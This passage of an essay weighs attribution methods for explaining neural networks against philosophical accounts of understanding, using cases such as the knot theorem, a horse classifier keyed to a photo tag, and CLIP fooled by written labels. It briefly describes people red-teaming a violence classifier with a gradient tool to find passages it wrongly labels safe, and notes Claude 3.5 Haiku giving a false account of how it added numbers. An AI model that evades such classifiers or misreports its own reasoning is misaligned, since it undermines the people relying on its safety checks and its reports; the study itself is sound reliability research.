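Here Re and Im stand for the real and imaginary parts. The effect of each number depends on the other two, so no list with one weight per input could have contained this formula. The slope turned out to be close to twice the signature, and the mathematicians guessed that the gap between them could not grow faster than the volume:

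|2σ − slope| < c₁ · volume + c₂,

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. Several large collections of knots fitted this guess, but it was false. The mathematicians managed to construct knots that broke it. They repaired the statement by bringing in the injectivity radius, r, which measures how narrow the space around the knot becomes at its tightest point, and proved that

|2σ − slope| ≤ c · volume / r³

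for some constant c. The volume and the injectivity radius had both been among the network's original inputs, but neither was among the three that stood out. Someone who had kept only the top three inputs and discarded the rest could not have stated the theorem.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis argued in a review, *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021), that people had exaggerated the network's role. He thought a conventional statistical analysis would probably have been enough for the knot result. The slope formula gives some support to this view. Since λ is positive, the slope always has the same sign as the real part of μ, so a simple table of correlations might well have pointed to that input. Davis also thought it misleading to say that the method guides intuition, because he believed it mainly helps mathematicians discard bad conjectures and notice a few that deserve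 more study.

That role is modest but useful when there are many possible relationships to investigate. People still have to do much of the work, beginning with deciding what to feed into the network. In *Guiding Intuition with Saliency Analysis*, a lecture on using this method in mathematics, Wagner (2023) gives the example of a network that has to find certain patterns in a reordering of the numbers from 1 to 50. If the input is a plain list, the network quickly learns to find the places where a number is followed by a smaller one. It struggles with a mirror-image version of the task, finding each number that appears later in the list than the number one above it in value. It easily learns both tasks when the input is a grid of zeros and ones.

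The method also needs a problem where some inputs matter more than others. Wagner describes a function that takes a string of 1,000 zeros and ones and outputs whether the number of ones is odd or even. Flipping any digit changes the answer, so every input is equally important. This function is very hard for a network to learn, and even if a network learned it, ranking the inputs would not help a mathematician decide where to start.

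### Finding a classifier's failures

Attributions have also exposed real errors. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined a classifier that seemed good at recognising horses. For some horse pictures, attribution maps highlighted a corner that contained no part of the horse, where a small line of text named the source of the photograph. This tag appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures in a standard dataset.

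The researchers then edited some images. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, it reported a horse. The map showed them where to look, and they already knew that a line of text is not part of a horse. But they needed the edits to establish that the classifier relied on the tag, because a map may highlight a tag that the classifier ignores, as Adebayo and colleagues found. The horse classifier's flaw was also of a kind that maps are good at revealing. It was visible, confined to one place, and obviously wrong to anyone who looked there.

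Ziegler and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, used attributions to look for new failures. They trained a language model as a classifier to detect fiction in which somebody gets hurt, and paid people to write violent passages that it would wrongly label safe. A writing tool highlighted the words to which the classifier was most sensitive, suggested replacements, and showed the classifier's new score after each edit. People took an average of 13 minutes to find a failure with the tool and 20 minutes without it.

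A gradient suits this task well because it can show the writer which small change will lower the score, and the writer learns almost immediately whether the change worked. The tool also suggested words, so the highlighting doesn't account for all of the 7 minutes saved. People still had to invent the scenes, and they had to judge for themselves whether an edited passage described an injury, since they were trying to fool the classifier. After Ziegler and colleagues retrained the classifier on failures that people had found, finding a new one took 26 minutes with the tool and 44 without it.

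## Does attribution meet philosophers' accounts of understanding?

Participants in several of those experiments felt they understood an AI system whose answers they could hardly predict. Philosophers also distinguish the feeling of understanding from understanding itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), Carl Hempel, a leading theorist of scientific explanation, was wary of the notion of understanding because a bad explanation can satisfy people as much as a good one. Henk de Regt replied in 2004 that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, and philosophers have since proposed many accounts of what understanding requires.

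On most of these accounts, understanding involves connections between facts. You can know that it is raining while knowing hardly anything else about the weather, but you need to know more to understand rain. Somebody could also know in isolation that income had a weight of 0.4, and so may still understand little about the decision.

### Seeing consequences without calculating

De Regt's account comes closest to the everyday idea of an intuitive grasp. He considers a theory intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences in general terms, without exact calculation. According to a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, scientists understand a phenomenon if they have an explanation of it that draws on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and doesn't contradict itself. Intelligibility depends on people's skills as well as the theory, so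 equations that baffle a student may be intelligible to a physicist. De Regt thinks scientists develop these skills through practice in a stable environment, much as Kahneman and Klein's experts do.

Someone who understands the three-dial machine, y = a + b · c, in this way sees at once that c determines whether increasing b raises or lowers the display, that b does nothing when c is 0, and that the display can never go above 2. Sobol's first-order indices of 3/4, 0 and 0 show none of this, nor whether increasing a raises or lowers the display.

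Signed weights do better because they show which way changing each input moves the total. This makes a weighted sum with only a few terms one of the easiest formulas to understand. But if the sum approximates a neural network, people can use it to predict what the network will do only where the two agree.

De Regt's conditions may also be too easy to meet. The review raises the concern that just-so stories, made up afterwards to fit the facts, could satisfy them. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, said that it added 36 and 59 by adding the ones and carrying the 1. This account gives the right answer, involves no contradiction, and lets anyone predict the model's other sums as long as the model gets them right, but it isn't how the model reached 95. *Understanding and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* raises the related objection that, by de Regt's criterion, physicists already seem to understand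 quantum mechanics, although Richard Feynman said that nobody does.

### Answering what-if questions

According to the same review, de Regt accepts that in some contexts the length of a shadow explains the height of the flagpole that casts it. Philosophers usually expect a theory of explanation to rule this out, and James Woodward's 2003 theory gives a reason to do so. In his account, one thing causes another if changing the first, without interfering with the second in any other way, would change the second. Shortening a flagpole shortens its shadow, but shortening the shadow with a lamp doesn't change the flagpole. Woodward holds that an explanation has to show how the outcome would have differed if its causes had been different.

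A program that estimates flagpole heights from photographs might rightly give the shadow a large weight. By Woodward's standard, the shadow would then help explain the program's estimate but not the flagpole's height.

Stephen Grimm draws a psychological conclusion from this view. A mechanic who understands engines can anticipate how a change in one part will affect the others, even in an unfamiliar engine. Grimm compares this knowledge to a map that can move. When one quantity on the map takes a new value, the person must be able to work out which others will change.

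Stefan Buijsman has applied Woodward's theory to explanations of AI systems. On this account, an explanation is a generalisation that shows what would happen in other cases, and it is deeper if it covers more cases, is more accurate or uses more abstract variables. The dial machine shows how much depth a list of slopes can have. With every dial at 1, the slopes are 1, 1 and 1, which gives the approximation

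y ≈ a + b + c − 1.

The true display exceeds this by

(a + b · c) − (a + b + c − 1) = (1 − b)(1 − c).

The error is zero as long as either b or c stays at 1. If both drop, the error is 0.01 when they reach 0.9, 1 when they reach 0, and 4 when they reach −1. The slopes therefore give a shallow explanation, as long as the user knows roughly how far it holds. The formula y = a + b · c is deeper because it covers every setting exactly.

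The Integrated Gradients scores, 1, 1/2 and 1/2, divide the current reading of 2 among the dials, so they are not a generalisation of this kind. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such scores may not even show which way a small change would move the output. A list of thresholds, such as the numbers of loans at which a bank's program would approve an applicant, contains no weights but meets Woodward's standard much better.

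It is less clear whether understanding also requires knowing the mechanism. Bradford Skow argues that a person who knows that acid turned a strip of litmus paper red may still not understand why it did. Grimm objects that this would rule out most everyday understanding. People seem to understand that their eyes are watering because they are chopping onions, even if they know nothing about how onions cause this. Paulina Sliwa holds that people in such cases have some understanding, though perhaps not much.

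Woodward's theory can explain why both sides have a point. The cook knows that the tears will stop if the chopping stops. Someone who also knows that cut onions release an irritating vapour can work out that goggles would help. Knowing the mechanism lets a person answer more what-if questions, but the cook can answer some without it.

### Mapping what depends on what

In *Beyond Explanation*, Dellsén argues that people can understand something without being able to explain it. On this view, people understand a phenomenon when they grasp a model of what it does and doesn't depend on, and they understand it better as the model becomes more accurate and comprehensive. Learning that something makes no difference can therefore improve understanding, as it did for gravity when Galileo showed that heavier objects do not fall faster.

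Some weights provide this negative knowledge. If the inputs vary independently, a total Sobol index of zero shows that an input makes no difference anywhere in the range studied. A zero from Integrated Gradients is much less informative, because it may only mean that the input is at its baseline value.

Even an accurate list of weights covers only the links between inputs and output. For Haufe and colleagues' disease model, the list would include a weight for age, but it wouldn't show that the model needs age because normal blood pressure depends on it.

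Linnemann and Michels (2026), in *Scientific understanding as dependency-grasping*, object that knowing what depends on what isn't enough. They use a standard model of a predator and its prey, such as lynx and hares:

dx/dt = αx − βxy

dy/dt = δxy − γy.

Here x is the number of hares and y the number of lynx, and the left-hand sides are the rates at which these numbers change. Hares multiply at rate α and lynx die at rate γ, while β and δ measure how much hunting harms the hares and benefits the lynx. Even an accurate and complete map of arrows between these quantities would not show that the two populations rise and fall in a cycle.

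Even someone who can't solve the equations can see this from them. The right side of the first is x(α − βy), so hares increase whenever there are fewer than α/β lynx. The right side of the second is y(δx − γ), so lynx increase whenever there are more than γ/δ hares. If both animals are scarce, the hares multiply until there is enough food for the lynx to multiply too. Eventually there are so many lynx that the hares decline. The lynx then starve, and the hares recover. Anyone who can follow this reasoning understands the model by de Regt's criterion.

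Adding weights to the arrows would help only a little. The terms βxy and δxy are products, like b · c, so the effect of an extra hare depends on how many lynx there are. Fixed weights that were right at one moment in the cycle would soon be wrong.

Linnemann and Michels also argue that scientific understanding includes knowing a model's limits. Physicists can treat a basketball as a point with no spin when they estimate the best angle for a shot, but not when they advise a player about spin. A hobbyist might know the same equation without knowing when it fails. Likewise, two people can read the same attribution when only one of them knows its baseline and how far it holds beyond the case it explains. Sarpong and Commey's checklist for publishing attributions would give both readers much of this knowledge.

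Linnemann and Michels suggest repairing Dellsén's account by judging people's maps partly by how much of the accepted scientific model the maps preserve. This works well for hares and lynx, where the full model is two lines long. For a neural network, the full model is a table of perhaps billions of parameters, which nobody can take in. Their proposal partly allows for this problem, since they think a rough map and a detailed model together can give more understanding than either alone.

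### Recognising what an explanation is about

People can also have a correct explanation without grasping it. In *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, Strevens (2024) describes a biology student who has to use an "effective population", a number that modellers substitute for the true population because real animals don't choose their mates at random. The student memorises formulas for calculating it and gets the right answers in the exam, but doesn't know why modellers replace the true number or what to do in an unfamiliar case.

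Strevens argues that this student lacks an ability to recognise things. On his account, you grasp what a dog is to the extent that you can reliably tell many kinds of dog from other animals without help. The student can find the effective population only in the cases that the formulas cover, and so has a slight grasp of it.

Recognising a property can still be too mechanical to count as grasping it. Suppose mathematicians call a prime number between 15 and 30 a "thrime". Someone who has merely memorised 17, 19, 23 and 29 can identify every thrime without knowing what a thrime is. Similarly, chicken sexers tell male chicks from female ones by differences they barely notice, and this skill adds little to their grasp of what male and female are. Strevens therefore requires that people recognise a property using the same knowledge that allows them to think about it.

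Before researchers helped them describe their cues, the neonatal nurses may have resembled the chicken sexers. They could recognise infected infants, but they had presumably learned what an infection was from their training, not from those cues. If so, Strevens would say that their skill added little to their grasp of infection, even if it saved lives.

This account also helps explain why attribution maps worked for the horse pictures and not for the foxes. Viewers immediately recognised a highlighted line of text, but they couldn't tell which property of a fox's ears the classifier responded to. Someone who can't pick out that property in a new picture does not grasp the explanation, even if the map is correct.

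How much an explanation conveys depends on what its audience already knows. If a friend arrives late and says "traffic", you understand because you know how traffic delays people. A list of weights may work the same way for a loan officer who knows why lenders worry about debt. This suggests that attributions are most useful to people who already understand much about the system, such as the mathematicians who used three highlighted inputs to arrive at a theorem about knots.

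Strevens regards grasp as only the first step. A child who has learned the definition of a prime number can recognise primes, but probably can't prove anything about them. To understand why something happened, a person must grasp an explanation that is correct. The scores 1, 1/2 and 1/2 for the dial machine are easy to grasp, but they leave out the multiplication.

### Useful falsehoods

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks methods such as LIME don't provide correct explanations. LIME's weighted sum works differently from the neural network it explains and sometimes gives different answers. Rudin argued in 2019 that if the sum always gave the same answers, we could use it instead of the network. If it disagrees in a tenth of cases, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and people can't trust the rest. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin recommends models simple enough to understand directly,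 which are often about as accurate.

Defenders of LIME reply that this standard would rule out much of science. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates a gas's pressure and volume to its temperature, treating molecules as if they took up no space and did not attract one another. Physicists have a more accurate equation that allows for both, but students still learn something about gases from the simple law. On this view, LIME's weighted sum is a similar idealisation, a deliberate falsehood that helps people understand. It makes the formula simple enough to use, sets unimportant factors to zero, and picks out one of the many patterns in the network.

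This is a good reply to the claim that a false formula can never provide understanding. It doesn't show that a particular LIME explanation succeeds, because anyone can invent a simple, false formula. The defenders accept that the formula must also predict the network's behaviour well.

The comparison is weakest where LIME gives an input zero weight. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Strevens argued in earlier work that the gas law can ignore the forces between distant molecules because they make no difference to the behaviour it explains. But with the three dials at 1, 0 and 1 and a neutral value of 0, LIME and Integrated Gradients both give b zero weight, although b is the only dial that can raise the display. A reader who took the zero to mean that b doesn't matter would have learned something false and useless.

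Physicists also know under what conditions the gas law fails. Someone who receives a list of LIME weights knows when the weights fail only if the analyst has tested how far from the case they hold. With such a test, Rudin's objection is much weaker, because people can tell which explanations to rely on.

Philosophers disagree about how much falsehood understanding can tolerate. In *Scientific understanding*, de Regt (2015) holds that the crucial condition for understanding is intelligibility, not truth. The physicist Lord Kelvin thought that to understand something in physics was to be able to make a mechanical model of it. In *Kelvin’s dictum revived*, de Regt rejects this as a general rule because quantum theory doesn't fit it, but argues that mechanical models can give understanding even if they aren't true descriptions of reality.

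Catherine Elgin compares an idealised model to a paint sample that is slightly off the true shade but still shows you the colour. Angela Potochnik argues that scientists can get some causal patterns right only by misdescribing the rest of a complicated system. Dellsén holds that inaccuracy always counts against a model, but that covering more can outweigh it.

Strevens holds that false parts of a model are harmless only when they concern things that make no difference, so on his view the zero for dial b is an error. Potochnik could accept the zero in an explanation that concerned only the effect of a. Neither view requires us to accept it as an answer to the question of how to raise the display.

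### One decision or the whole system?

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) think the larger problem is that attributions explain one decision at a time. Their example is CLIP, an image model trained to match pictures with text from the internet. CLIP classified an apple as a phone if it had a label reading "phone" stuck on it. Ordinary reliability tests had not predicted this. An attribution map could highlight the label, but it would not explain why the label mattered more than the apple.

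Researchers who examined CLIP's internal parts found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This made the mistake easy to explain and let them predict how CLIP would treat written labels in other images. Kästner and Crook point out that a similar weakness would be dangerous in an airport weapons scanner, which nobody can test on every possible input. They conclude that AI researchers should study trained networks as biologists study organisms, by working out what the parts do and how they work together.

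They call the result a holistic explanation and distinguish it from a global one. Sobol indices and plots of a model's average output against one input are global, but they show almost nothing about how the model works.

The example is a strong reason to study mechanisms, but it doesn't show that people need a complete account of one. The researchers needed to know about only a few neurons to predict the effect of labels. Researchers rarely know more than that, since even the best attribution graphs capture only a small part of a language model's computation. Gutenkunst and colleagues' sloppy models also suggest that people can predict some systems well without knowing most of the details.

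Kästner and Crook accept that existing methods can be enough to explain particular decisions, so their disagreement with the defenders of LIME is partly about how much understanding people need. Most philosophers agree that understanding comes in degrees. Dellsén adds that context determines how much someone needs before we say they understand. A refused applicant who learns that paying off one loan would lead to approval may understand the refusal well enough to act on it. The person responsible for the airport scanner needs to know how it will treat objects it has never seen, and a thousand explanations of past decisions might not provide that.

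### The model or the world?

A person can understand a theory fully but understand little of what it is about. Dellsén gives the example of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed burning objects released. Someone could master the theory without learning much about heat, because the theory is false. Similarly, a doctor could fully understand LIME's weighted sum without understanding the neural network it approximates, or understand the network without understanding the disease it predicts.

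John Greco distinguishes the thing a person understands from whatever represents it. A driver normally looks at the fuel gauge to learn about the fuel, although a mechanic might want to understand the gauge itself. Like the mechanic, an auditor wants to understand a bank's program itself, while a scientist who uses a neural network to study a disease is more like the driver.

Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that the main obstacle to scientists' understanding is often "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is supposed to represent, rather than the network's opacity. Doctors already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to skin cancer, so a network that classifies photographs of moles can help them understand the disease, even if they can't follow its calculations. Sullivan contrasts this with a similar network meant to detect people's sexual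 orientation from photographs of their faces, which has no comparable evidence behind it.

Haufe and colleagues' two-sensor example supports Sullivan's point. The formula x₁ − x₂ is fully transparent, but a neuroscientist who knew only the formula might think that both sensors had picked up the brain's response. To interpret the weights correctly, the neuroscientist needs evidence about what each sensor measures, which the formula can't provide.

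But opacity can also keep people from noticing a weak link. A classifier that distinguishes huskies from wolves might seem to have good evidence behind it, since the two animals look different and the classifier gets most of its test pictures right. If it is responding to snow in the background, that evidence concerns the wrong link. Scientists have to find out what a model is using before they can tell which evidence they need, and an attribution map that highlights the snow can help them do that.
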